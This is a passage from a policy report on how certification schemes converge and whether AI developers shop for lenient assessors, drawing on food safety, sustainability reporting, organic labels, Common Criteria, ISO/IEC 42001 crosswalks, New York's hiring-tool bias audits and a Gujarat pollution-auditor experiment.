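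GFSI published requirements for certification schemes instead of writing another standard for factories. It compares each scheme with these requirements, a process it calls benchmarking. GFSI examines a private scheme's governance rules as well as the content of its standard, so good hygiene requirements are not enough if the scheme's rules on conflicts of interest are poor. Supermarkets can then accept a certificate from any recognised scheme.

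Recognition began to matter in the United States when Wal-Mart, the largest buyer, told food suppliers to get their factories certified under a recognised scheme, with the first certificates due in the second half of 2008. According to *The Evolution of the Global Food Safety Initiative* (2023), 12 recognised programmes had issued more than 150,000 certificates in 162 countries by 2021.

GFSI raised the common standard, at least on paper, by tightening its requirements with every edition. It added food fraud after traders in Europe sold horsemeat as beef, and it made unannounced audits optional and later mandatory, after years of resistance. EFSIS, one of the first four schemes that GFSI recognised, dropped out because it could not meet a new rule barring scheme owners from carrying out the audits. A Dutch organisation split its early scheme into an international version, which GFSI recognises,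 and a local one for traditional producers.

*The Evolution of the Global Food Safety Initiative* describes persistent doubts among governments, journalists and food companies about how well auditors worked, even after the rules improved. GFSI eventually concluded that it was not enough to benchmark schemes, and began to set requirements for auditors' professional qualifications.

Many customers also kept auditing their suppliers. GFSI's *Position on the complementary role of 3rd party and 2nd party audits* (2021) says that people had misread its slogan, "once certified, recognised everywhere", as a plan to replace customers' audits. It says those audits should cover only what is specific to the customer's brand, and acknowledges criticism that they repeat checks a certifier has already made. Some of the duplication that GFSI set out to end therefore remained after 20 years.

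Buyers also do not have to treat matching standards as equals. GFSI counts a programme of the US Department of Agriculture as "technically equivalent", but *Buyers Reluctance Toward USDA GAP Audit Programs* (2025) reports that major buyers hesitate to accept the department's farm standards. The department's auditors checked 3,882 farms in 2020, while four private schemes had certified 13,514 sites, including some factories. For government programmes, GFSI compares only the content of the standard, not the governance rules, which may partly explain buyers' caution, though this is a guess.

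### A merger in sustainability reporting

By 2020, companies could choose among several standards for reporting climate risks to investors. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) had measures for each industry, the International Integrated Reporting Council (IIRC) had a general framework, and the Climate Disclosure Standards Board (CDSB) had its own framework. None of the three certified companies, so their merger is evidence about how standards converge, but not about how systems for checking compliance do.

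The IFRS Foundation, whose accounting standards most large economies use, proposed a single sustainability board in September 2020. IOSCO (2020), the international association of securities regulators, backed the proposal in December. SASB and the IIRC merged in June 2021. Eco-Business' *SASB and IIRC merge to establish ‘legitimacy’ in sustainability reporting* notes that the G7's finance ministers endorsed the proposed board at about the same time.

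The foundation announced the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) in November 2021. IAS Plus' *IFRS Foundation and Value Reporting Foundation approve consolidation* (2022) says that the foundation finished absorbing the CDSB the following February. It absorbed the merged SASB and IIRC in August 2022 (IFRS Foundation, 2022) and used SASB's standards as a key starting point for its own. The whole process took less than two years.

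The consolidation of sustainability standards went quickly, partly because the parties left out their hardest disagreement, which was over how to cover a company's wider effects. IAS Plus' *IOSCO calls for globally consistent, comparable, and reliable sustainability standards* (2021) explains that regulators wanted a common baseline of information that bears on a company's value, with room for other rules on its wider effects. For example, if a factory pollutes a river and is unlikely ever to pay for it, investors may have no financial reason to care, even though people downstream want to know. The Global Reporting Initiative, whose standards cover such effects, stayed independent, and the EU wrote standards that cover both company value and wider effects.

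The result gives investors firmer standards than before, but it is narrower than some of its rivals and depends on governments to adopt it. S&P Global (2026), the rating agency's parent company, counted 28 jurisdictions that had adopted the ISSB's standards by April 2026, some only as voluntary rules, and 12 more that planned to. But OneStop ESG reports that in June 2026 Brazil dropped mandatory reporting and let companies explain why they do not comply.

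### One legal meaning for "organic"

In the 1980s, American states and private certifiers defined "organic" differently. A baker who bought flour from one state and raisins from another could have trouble showing that the bread was organic under any set of rules. Much of the industry wanted a national standard, and Congress ordered one in the Organic Foods Production Act of 1990.

The Department of Agriculture took until 1997 to propose the rule. The draft did not rule out genetic engineering, irradiation or sewage sludge used as fertiliser, and more than 275,000 people and organisations sent comments, most of them hostile. The final rule, published in December 2000, banned all three. It came fully into force in October 2002, 12 years after the act.

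The national standard was stricter than the weakest rules it replaced. But it also limits how strict certifiers can be, because a certifier accredited by the department may not require farmers who use its own mark to exceed the federal rules. Certifiers can therefore no longer win customers by writing a tougher organic standard, as some had done before. Farmers who thought the federal rules too weak have created additional labels. The Real Organic Project, for instance, began in 2018 partly because the department allowed organic certification of crops grown without soil.

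Congress replaced competing organic standards with a single legal definition, but certifiers still compete, and farmers choose and pay one of several dozen. The single definition did not stop fraud either. A group of Midwestern farmers sold more than $140 million of grain as organic between 2010 and 2017, much of it conventional. The Department of Agriculture introduced stricter supervision and inspection rules in 2024.

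### Security certificates that cross borders

By the early 1990s, the United States, Canada and several European countries had separate criteria for testing the security of the computer equipment they bought, so a firewall maker could end up paying for much the same evaluation several times. The governments merged their criteria into one standard, the Common Criteria. In 1998, the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany agreed to accept one another's certificates. More than 30 countries now take part.

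The vendor lists the security claims it wants examined and pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate the product against them. A national body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. An "evaluation assurance level" from EAL1 to EAL7 indicates how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. At EAL2, the laboratory tests the product and studies its design. At EAL4, it also examines source code and tries more capable attacks. Because the level does not depend on how much security the vendor claimed, a product with modest claims can receive a high level.

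At first, the countries recognised each other's certificates up to EAL4. In 2014, they lowered the limit to EAL2 for most products. They still accept more demanding evaluations if the laboratory worked from a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements that governments, vendors and laboratories write together for one type of product, such as firewalls. A profile fixes the claims and specifies many of the tests, which leaves less to the laboratory's judgement.

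Countries that shared a standard, an evaluation method and a system for inspecting one another still didn't trust each other's deeper evaluations enough to accept them automatically. Several European countries do recognise one another's higher-level evaluations for smart cards and similar devices, where a small number of experienced laboratories share detailed knowledge of the attacks.

| Case | Who forced convergence | How long it took | The common level | What stayed different |
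|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety | Large buyers | About eight years to reach most big American suppliers | Higher on paper | Schemes, auditors' quality and customers' own audits |
| Sustainability reporting | Securities regulators and finance ministers | Under two years | Firmer for investors, narrower on wider effects | Rival standards on wider effects, and national laws |
| Organic food | Congress, with much of the industry asking for it | 12 years | Above the weakest rules, below some later labels | Certifiers |
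| IT security | Governments, as buyers | About five years to the first agreement | Recognition of most products fell from EAL4 to EAL2 in 2014 | Deeper evaluations |

### AI has no Walmart yet

No group of large AI buyers seems to have done what the supermarkets did. A few hospital chains or banks could publish minimum requirements for AI schemes, check each scheme's rules as well as its text, and refuse certificates from schemes that don't meet them. Some schemes would have to change. For example, the rule that drove EFSIS out would be a problem for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which owns AIUC-1 and also runs its technical tests.

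Benchmarking also takes continuous work. GFSI had to extend the deadline for recognised schemes to apply under its latest requirements by six months, to May 2026, because problems with its own governance had delayed applications.

The supermarkets had an advantage over AI buyers because the schemes they compared all covered food safety. GFSI has always kept animal welfare and the environment out of its requirements. AI schemes vary more in what they cover. HITRUST certifies security, and BSI's performance assessment tests a product's claims. A hospital group that accepted either one as "AI assurance" would be approving certification shopping. Benchmarking is more promising for a single purpose, such as the security of AI agents, which several groups are working on.

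A merger looks even less likely. The AICPA has become a partner of AIUC without giving up SOC 2, and the merger that created Global ACI concerned accreditation, not the content of any AI scheme. SASB and the IIRC were non-profits that could join an institution regulators already trusted, whereas AI schemes earn money from their own certificates and have no obvious institution to join. Schiff adds that whoever sets the accepted benchmark gains power over how AI develops, so an owner has reason to keep even an unprofitable scheme.

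Mutual recognition has advanced further, but only for the lightest kind of check. Agreements between accreditation bodies already cover ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which concern a company's procedures. No comparable agreement covers tests of models, which depend much more on the tester's skill. The Common Criteria countries set roughly the same limit on mutual recognition.

Article 39 of the EU's AI Act allows an assessor outside the EU to do the work of a notified body if its country has an agreement with the Union. Such agreements take years to negotiate, and each side must be satisfied with how the other supervises its assessors. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) sets out a five-year plan for governments and puts cross-border integration in its last two years.

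### How a crosswalk is made

Governments have so far put more effort into crosswalks, which are tables that match the provisions of one document to those of another. The maker lists the provisions of the first document and, next to each, every clause in the second that deals with a similar subject. The maker has to judge what counts as similar, and the finished table seldom shows whether a match is close or loose.

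NIST's *Crosswalk Documents* page lists matches between its AI Risk Management Framework and documents from Singapore, South Korea and Japan, as well as several ISO/IEC standards. NIST warns that a listing is not an endorsement and does not imply that either document fully covers the other. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Explaining the Crosswalk Between Singapore’s AI Verify Testing Framework* is more optimistic, describing the Singapore crosswalk as a guide to how adopting one framework can help meet the criteria of the other.

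Crosswalks do save companies work, but the NIST framework's match with ISO/IEC 42001 shows how much a single row can hide.

Under Measure 2.11 of the framework, an organisation should evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. The NIST-hosted crosswalk matches this to ISO/IEC guidance on assessing how a system affects individuals and societies. The vendor whose software shortlists fewer older applicants could write a thoughtful assessment of how unfair ranking affects people without comparing shortlisting rates by age. Both provisions address the same concern, but an auditor could accept quite different evidence for each.

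Under Measure 2.6, the organisation should have a system that it has "demonstrated to be safe". The measure's matches include guidance on testing, which is sensible, and on recording event logs. Logs help investigators after an accident, but keeping them does not show that the system is safe.

A crosswalk also doesn't show how many samples the assessor takes, how skilled the testers are, what counts as passing, or what the assessor loses by being wrong. To find out whether two assessments are equivalent, somebody would have to put the same systems, including some with known faults, through both and compare the results.

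### Checking the missing controls

Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (August 2026) reported an apparent gap in the same document. A company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must state which of the 38 controls in the standard's Annex A it applies. Tesseract Academy counted 281 references to the standard in the crosswalk and found that none pointed to Annex A.

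The count is correct. The crosswalk refers 79 times to the standard's main clauses and 202 times to Annex B, which gives guidance on implementing the controls, and never to Annex A. (One reference appears twice in the same row, so there are 280 different pairs.)

But the gap matters less than the headline suggests because the two annexes share their numbering. B.6.2.4, for example, is the guidance for control A.6.2.4. Together, the 202 references point to the guidance for all 38 controls, so a user can find each control by changing the B to an A. Tesseract Academy acknowledges that this step is mostly mechanical.

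Tesseract Academy, which sells audits of companies' AI claims, is wrong that this is the only public crosswalk to the standard. The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches ISO/IEC 42001 to Singapore's testing framework and lists all 38 Annex A controls. It has the opposite gap because it omits the main clauses, which contain requirements such as internal audits and management reviews, so someone who used it alone might prepare every control and still fail the certification audit.

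Tesseract Academy also points out that the NIST-hosted crosswalk follows the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, not the published edition. That is probably a small problem, because ISO normally allows only editorial changes at that stage. However, nobody seems to have checked the document very closely, since B.2.2 appears as "AI policy" in some rows and "Customers" in another.

A worse problem arises when someone uses two crosswalks in sequence. Suppose the ranking-software vendor has met NIST's fairness item and wants to know what that counts toward under AI Verify. The first crosswalk maps the item to the ISO/IEC guidance on effects on individuals and societies. The AI Verify Foundation's crosswalk then maps the corresponding controls to two processes on safety and one on inclusive growth. The vendor would reach none of AI Verify's nine fairness processes, because the foundation mapped those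 to the controls on developing and running a system.

The matches in both crosswalks are reasonable, but each is only a partial overlap, so following one match and then another may link items that have nothing in common. A direct crosswalk avoids this problem but can be very coarse. NIST (2023) matches a single category, on policies and procedures for managing risk, to processes under nine AI Verify headings. NIST (2025) extends the mapping to the risks of generative AI. Neither document commits the United States or Singapore to accepting the other's test results.

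### Europe writes its own standards

The EU's approach is closer to the American organic rules, with one legal standard for a whole market. In 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act. They adopted ISO/IEC texts for basic vocabulary, but for risk management and quality management they decided to write new standards instead of adopting ISO/IEC texts.

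The main reason is that the texts address risks to different parties. ISO usually defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the objectives of the organisation using the standard. The AI Act covers harm to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company might reasonably conclude that its software's age gap poses little risk to the business because few rejected applicants will ever sue, but under the Act the relevant risk is to the applicants, whether or not they sue.

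ISO/IEC 42001 does require a company to assess its effects on individuals, but it lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. A standard that gives a product a legal presumption of conformity can't leave that decision to the seller.

Europe's choice aligns its 27 member states at a level that should be higher than ISO/IEC 42001, but moves them away from the rest of the world. It has also been slow, since the quality-management standard came out three years after the request.

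### The same companies everywhere

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group on AI safety, in 2023. The same year, they joined the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Safety Initiative, and in 2024 they helped found the Coalition for Secure AI. Microsoft has also worked on harmonisation. NIST credits it with the ISO/IEC 42001 crosswalk, which Kim Lucy, a standards director at Microsoft, presented at a workshop that INCITS (2023), an American standards body, ran with NIST.

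Lucy was also one of two Microsoft employees among the ten advisers to Faveri and colleagues. Google's charitable arm funded the work, and Faveri and colleagues declare no conflicts of interest. They want rules to fit together partly so that international companies can't shop for the easiest jurisdiction.

This overlap may well bring the schemes closer together. A company that has to satisfy five schemes saves money if they have the same requirements, and its staff can carry a definition or a test from one committee to the next. Standards often converge this way. Despite its slips, the Microsoft crosswalk gave smaller companies a free mapping of requirements that they would otherwise have had to pay a consultant for.

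But committees with the same members could produce similar documents with the same weaknesses. If the developers on three committees all oppose a limit on how often a model may fail, none of the three texts will contain one, and a crosswalk between them will show close agreement without revealing the omission. A company can also support every initiative without being bound by any of them.

The evidence so far fits this second reading somewhat better. Having members in common has led schemes to develop shared vocabulary and crosswalks, and some schemes reuse each other's paperwork. But there is little sign that a failed test under one scheme counts against a product under another. Zenity saw little coordination among the initiatives on agent security, which would be surprising if common members were aligning them. It may be too early to expect coordination, since several of these initiatives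 were only months old and GFSI needed eight years and Walmart's involvement.

GFSI is also the best evidence that large companies can raise standards together. But its founders were supermarkets that bought the food and sold it under their own names. *The Evolution of the Global Food Safety Initiative* observes that none of the schemes GFSI recognised covered food retail, so the supermarkets tightened the rules for their suppliers and left their own shops out. The largest AI companies sell their own models but also buy AI tools from other firms, and they have much more reason to want strict checks on the tools they buy than on the models they sell.

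## Is certification shopping already happening in AI?

Most AI developers can choose their assessor, and many of their customers can't tell a strict certificate from a lenient one. Developers can therefore shop for a lenient assessor, but this isn't evidence that they do.

A refused or abandoned application would be the most direct evidence of certification shopping. If a developer withdrew from one certifier after a bad stage 1 audit and got a certificate from another a month later without changing anything, it was almost certainly shopping. Records of which clients changed certifiers would also help. A single move proves little, because companies change auditors over price or after a merger. But if clients kept leaving certifiers that report many major nonconformities for certifiers that report few, leniency would be a likely reason. Researchers could also submit the same system to several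 assessors, much as reporters did with an imaginary hip implant. Conflicting verdicts would show that shopping could work, but not that anyone had tried it.

Confidentiality rules keep most records of ISO/IEC 42001 audits out of public view. Outsiders can see dates, lists of certified services and press releases. The best evidence so far on certification shopping comes from the bias audits that New York City requires for hiring software, some of which are public.

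### Certificates older than the rules for certifiers

For about 19 months before ISO/IEC 42006 appeared in July 2025, companies could buy ISO/IEC 42001 certificates from auditors who had no AI-specific rules to follow. Tesseract Academy reports that the American accreditation body, ANAB, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 to Schellman on 24 September 2024, and that its Dutch counterpart accredited BSI that December.

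For the first nine months, no certifier had ANAB accreditation for this standard. When accreditation bodies began approving certifiers, they used older, more general requirements. Early certificates therefore provided less assurance than new ones, although Tesseract Academy stresses that this doesn't make them worthless or imply that anyone acted improperly.

A company that bought a certificate in early 2024 may have wanted an easy audit before the rules tightened, or it may have wanted to be first, and the date fits both motives. Renewals should be better evidence, because certificates from 2024 expire in 2027, when their holders will face auditors who work under the new rules. If many holders then move to certifiers without accreditation, there will be good reason to suspect certification shopping.

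Jose Costa's warning about cheap certifiers without accreditation suggests that unaccredited certificates are already on sale. It is hard to tell how many, because registers of accredited certifiers leave out the firms that sell them.

The registers have gaps even for accredited certifiers. In August 2026, Tesseract Academy searched 9,278 records in UKAS's public register and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, nine months after BSI announced its UKAS accreditation for that standard. The missing entry is a fault in the register and no reason to doubt BSI, but buyers could not use the register to check whether a certifier's claim to be accredited for the standard was true.

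The international database IAF CertSearch lets people check individual certificates but not list all those that one certifier has issued, so researchers can't use it to see which certifiers are gaining clients. Accreditation for ISO 27001 doesn't carry over to this standard, so Tesseract Academy sensibly advises buyers to ask when the certifier was accredited for it and to compare that date with the one on the certificate.

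### What AWS and Anthropic certified

In November 2024, AWS announced an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering four services: Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models from several companies; Q Business, an assistant for office staff; Textract, which extracts text from documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text.

The list did not include Rekognition, an AWS service that analyses images and can compare faces. Face comparison raises harder questions about bias and misuse than text extraction does, so AWS may have started with the easier services. The omission is weak evidence of this, because the list did include Bedrock, a major product, and companies often certify a few services first and add others later. The evidence would be stronger if the riskier services stayed off the certificate through several renewals.

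AWS also reported that its first surveillance audit, in November 2025, produced no findings. Either AWS manages these services well or its auditors were lenient. To judge which is more likely, a reader would need to know how often the same certifier finds nothing wrong at its other clients.

Anthropic announced its certificate from Schellman in January 2025, less than four months after ANAB accredited the firm. Anthropic can't have had many accredited firms to choose from, so this doesn't look like a search for a lenient certifier.

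The certificate's scope is harder to establish. Anthropic's help page lists ISO/IEC 42001 in an article about commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface for software developers. It refers users of the Free, Pro and Max versions of Claude to another page. The certificate may cover those versions too, since a help article does not define its scope.

Still, somebody with a free account could easily have misread the original announcement, in which Anthropic said it hoped the certificate would further assure the public of its commitment to AI safety. Anthropic lets people request its compliance documents through an online portal, but few readers of an announcement will do that. Including the certificate's scope in the announcement would have avoided the problem.

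### Audits without a common method

A company can shop between certifiers most easily when the certifiers claim to apply the same standard, but much of the research on AI auditing describes audits that follow no established standard.

*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) screened 4,259 documents and closely examined 58 on system integration audits, which look at how an AI model works with the data, software and people around it. For example, a hospital might check whether its record system garbles patients' data before passing it to a diagnostic model. At most two of the 58 documents (fewer than 5%) referred to an established standard or certification.

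The 58 documents contained more than 28 approaches and 33 qualities to assess, from technical performance to trust. Most of the audits lacked an external, independent auditor. One was presented as an audit of systems that detect skin cancer but measured only how well the models performed, not how doctors use the results.

A developer that wanted a flattering audit could find a suitable method in this collection. But nearly two-thirds of the documents propose or outline an audit approach instead of applying an existing one, and only about a third describe a result such as pass or fail. Davis and colleagues searched databases in November 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, and excluded ISO and IEEE standards. Their review is good evidence that the field is young, but it provides little evidence of how companies choose certifiers.

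The review also shows that clients don't always narrow an audit to protect themselves. Auditors of the hiring platform Pymetrics examined a single product partly because they lacked access to other tools.

### New York's law on hiring software

Many employers have published bias audits under New York City's Local Law 144. The law covers automated employment decision tools, which help employers decide whom to hire or promote. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*, an employer may use such a tool only if it has ensured that a bias audit was done and has given the required notices. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

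The employer hires an independent auditor every year and posts a summary of the results. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the group selected most often to get an "impact ratio". If a tool selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. A rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

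The audits cover only sex and race or ethnicity. Suppose an employer in New York used the ranking software that treats men and women almost equally but shortlists older applicants a third less often than younger ones. The summary would show the ratio of 0.94 for women, but the ratio of 0.67 for older applicants would not have to appear anywhere. A vendor with this problem doesn't need to find a lenient auditor, because the law doesn't require audits to check for age bias.

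Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023 (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. Each of the other employers may have broken the law, not used such tools, or decided that the law did not cover its tools. Outsiders can't tell which, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

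Employers have a lot of room to conclude that they don't need an audit. The law covers a tool if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight and an interview and a written test 30% each. The employer needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 33% for the score, 34% for the interview and 33% for the test, it may no longer need one, although the software still affects many decisions.

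Changing the weights to avoid an audit would be very close to shopping for a scope. Nobody outside the company would see the change, and an employer might also make it because it had come to trust its interviewers more.

### Bad results that employers kept private

Some employers had a tool audited and then withheld or removed the report. In interviews for a companion study by Groves and colleagues, several audit firms said that clients had paid for an audit of a tool the law covered but declined to publish the audit. Wright and colleagues identified an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not reply to their questions about the removal, and it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

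Employers have an incentive to hide a bad result. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year. A discrimination lawsuit could cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 might help somebody bring one. An employer's lawyers could reasonably advise it to risk the fine.

The audit firms' accounts of employers hiding bad audits are the closest thing in AI to the hidden failures that make certification shopping work. They are still some way short of proof, because the firms gave no names or numbers, and an employer that hides a bad audit hasn't necessarily gone to an easier auditor for a better one.

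The published results give mixed evidence that employers select favorable results to publish. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many tools, perhaps most, break the 0.8 rule of thumb, yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below it, which suggests selection. But in *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later assembled a larger collection of 116 audits from 44 reports, and 53% of those audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

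These figures conflict less than they appear to. The 13 different reports in the earlier study had about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are below 0.8 and the ratios are independent, a report with 30 ratios has roughly a 50% chance of including at least one below 0.8. Employers therefore do publish some unfavourable numbers, and the case that they widely hide others depends more on the interviews than on the published ratios.

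Gerchick and colleagues also provide rare data on whether clients change auditors. They could match 13 of 25 reports from 2023 with a report from 2024, and almost all of these employers and vendors had kept the same auditor. This is only weak evidence against shopping, because even if one client in ten switched every year to get an easier audit, there would be a one-in-four chance that none of the 13 did.

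Clients that publish two years in a row are also likely to be satisfied with their auditor. The 12 reports without a successor might be more informative. Those organisations may have stopped using the tool, posted the new report where the researchers couldn't find it, or received a result they didn't want to publish.

### How two honest audits could differ

Companies can gain from shopping only if auditors differ, and New York's auditors clearly do. About one in six reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection relied on test data instead of records of real applicants. Some auditors used scores from a random-number generator. Random scores give every group about the same chance of doing well, so the ratios between groups come out close to 1 however the tool treats real people.

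Auditors also had to choose which group to compare the others with. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, and 50% and 44% of two large ones. An auditor who divides by the highest rate gives the 44% group a ratio of 0.73, while one who excludes the small group gives it a ratio of 0.88. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which can happen only if the auditor did not use the highest rate as the benchmark.

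Missing data adds further uncertainty, because the race or sex of some applicants was unknown in 83% of the audits. Suppose a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and also assessed 50 people of unknown sex. The true ratio of women's selection rate to men's would be 0.53 if all 50 were women it rejected, and 1.2 if all 50 were women it selected.

Gerchick and colleagues ran this calculation on the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. The 70% figure is an extreme case, since missing applicants rarely all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the share dropped to 28%.

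One auditor declared that tools had "passed" various standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may be lenient, or clients whose tools failed may not have published their reports.

An employer that knew about these differences could pick an auditor whose methods would make its software look better. The study doesn't show that any employer did so, and many of the differences probably arose because the rules were new and left much open to interpretation.

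### Two reviews of the same audits

New York's State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how New York City enforced its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city's department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

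As far as the public record shows, nobody has compared two certifiers' assessments of the same AI system in this way, so this comparison is a useful substitute. It suggests that strictness can vary enormously even when reviewers have the same documents and apply the same law. But the reviewers were checking whether published audits met the law's requirements, not testing the hiring tools, and some of the potential problems might have been harmless.

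The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It relied on complaints to find offenders, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. An employer that hid a bad audit during those two years ran little risk of being caught.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and agreed to ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still writing about "enforcement gaps". In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the department had gained money, staff and a research division under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The firm advised companies to list the hiring tools they use.

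DLA Piper and WilmerHale both sell advice on such investigations, and WilmerHale's warning also covers prices, subscriptions and chatbots, so it is unclear how much attention bias audits will get. Stricter enforcement would make it riskier to hide an audit. It might also increase shopping, because employers that can no longer hide a bad result have more reason to look for an auditor who will give them a good one.

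### Allegations about security certificates

In March 2026, IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* reported that an anonymous whistleblower had accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 assessments and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. Delve's chief executive denied the allegations and called them "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance.

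The allegations are unproven, and they concern security assessments, not AI certificates. They matter here mainly because some AI schemes reuse security reports as evidence. In the alleged arrangement, a software supplier steers its customers to an auditor, so a company could end up with a lenient auditor without looking for one. Researchers should also look for this arrangement in AI.

### Mostly immaturity, with some hiding

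| Evidence | More likely explanation | Strength as evidence of shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Certificates from before ISO/IEC 42006 | A new market that started before its rules | Very weak |
| AWS's four certified services | Gradual certification | Very weak |
| Integration audits without a common standard | Immaturity | None |
| New York employers that say the law doesn't cover them | A mixture of avoidance and honest judgement | Moderate for choosing a scope, though their motives are unknown |
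| Bias audits that clients bought and did not publish | Fear of lawsuits | Fairly strong for hiding results, weak for changing auditors |
| Repeat bias audits by the same auditor | Satisfied clients | Weak evidence against shopping |
| Allegations about Delve | Unknown | None unless somebody proves them |

No case in the table shows a developer failing with one assessor and passing with a more lenient one. A young market would produce most of this evidence even if every company were honest. The exception is New York, where some employers hid their audits and others may have arranged their hiring to avoid needing an audit. Both groups are mainly companies that use AI rather than develop it, and a frontier developer choosing a certifier may behave differently.

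Researchers could better judge whether certification shopping is happening if they had these records: all applications to each certifier, including withdrawn ones; the number of refusals and major nonconformities that each certifier reports; every client's previous certifier; and the scope of each certificate over time. They could then check whether clients who received bad findings were more likely to leave, and whether their next certifier was more lenient. Certifiers and their clients already hold most of this information.

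For now, the lack of proven cases is only slightly reassuring. The announcements, registers and certificates that outsiders can see would look much the same even if one in five ISO/IEC 42001 clients had changed certifiers last year to escape a bad finding.

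## Which rules make shopping harder, and what do they cost?

Nobody has yet found an AI developer leaving a strict certifier for an easier one, but experience in older markets suggests that some developers would gain by doing so. Governments, buyers and insurers could reduce that gain in several ways, each of which works against only some kinds of shopping.

| Rule | Choosing an easier scheme | Choosing an easier certifier | Narrowing the scope |
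|---|---|---|---|
| A third party assigns and pays the assessor | Still possible | Blocked | Blocked only if the third party also sets the scope |
| An overseer inspects assessors | Still possible | Harder | Harder, if inspectors check scopes |
| A public register lists every attempt | Harder, if it covers all schemes | Harder | Visible to buyers who look |
| Developers must carry insurance | Less useful, as the insurer makes its own checks | A lenient insurer loses money | Blocked for the harms the policy covers |
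| One scheme is compulsory | Blocked | Still possible | Blocked only if the scheme fixes the scope |

### An experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. In 1996, its High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year and report to the state's pollution board. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor.

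The court had anticipated problems, so an audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, a firm could audit the same plant for only three years in a row, and the board could disqualify auditors who filed false reports. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that these safeguards had achieved little. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees (then about $800). Plants paid 24,000 on average, and auditors and plants both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

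The three-year limit is a form of mandatory rotation, which people often suggest as a remedy. Three former heads of the SEC, the US securities regulator, supported it for company auditors, but Congress left it out of its 2002 audit reform. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation does little by itself. A plant that has to change auditors can choose another lenient one, so auditors still gain from a reputation for leniency.

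The researchers and the pollution board randomly divided 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. For two years, 240 plants carried on as before. The other 233 had a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
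- Staff from engineering colleges, which never audited these plants themselves, repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise checks at some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with actual emissions. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit on particles such as soot and dust, but the colleges found that only 41% did. Auditors had also reported 73% of the plants as emitting between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Many auditors seem to have written down a figure that would pass without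 looking suspiciously good.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported compliance in 29% of readings. The new system cut this by about 80%, to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (15 of them in the second year) and reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the change wasn't due to better auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average and mostly at the dirtiest plants. An honest report put those plants at the greatest risk, since the board kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, the board had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten. Pollution would probably have fallen much less if the board had never acted on honest audits.

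The researchers introduced the parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think each part depended on the others. Assigning auditors at random would not have helped much if the fee had stayed too low to pay for measurements. Auditors could have pocketed a higher fee if nobody had checked their work. With back-checks alone, plants would still have chosen their own auditors, and lenient auditors would still have won clients. The researchers have some evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own, but it doesn't come from a randomized comparison. A legislature that copied only one part therefore couldn't expect the same result.

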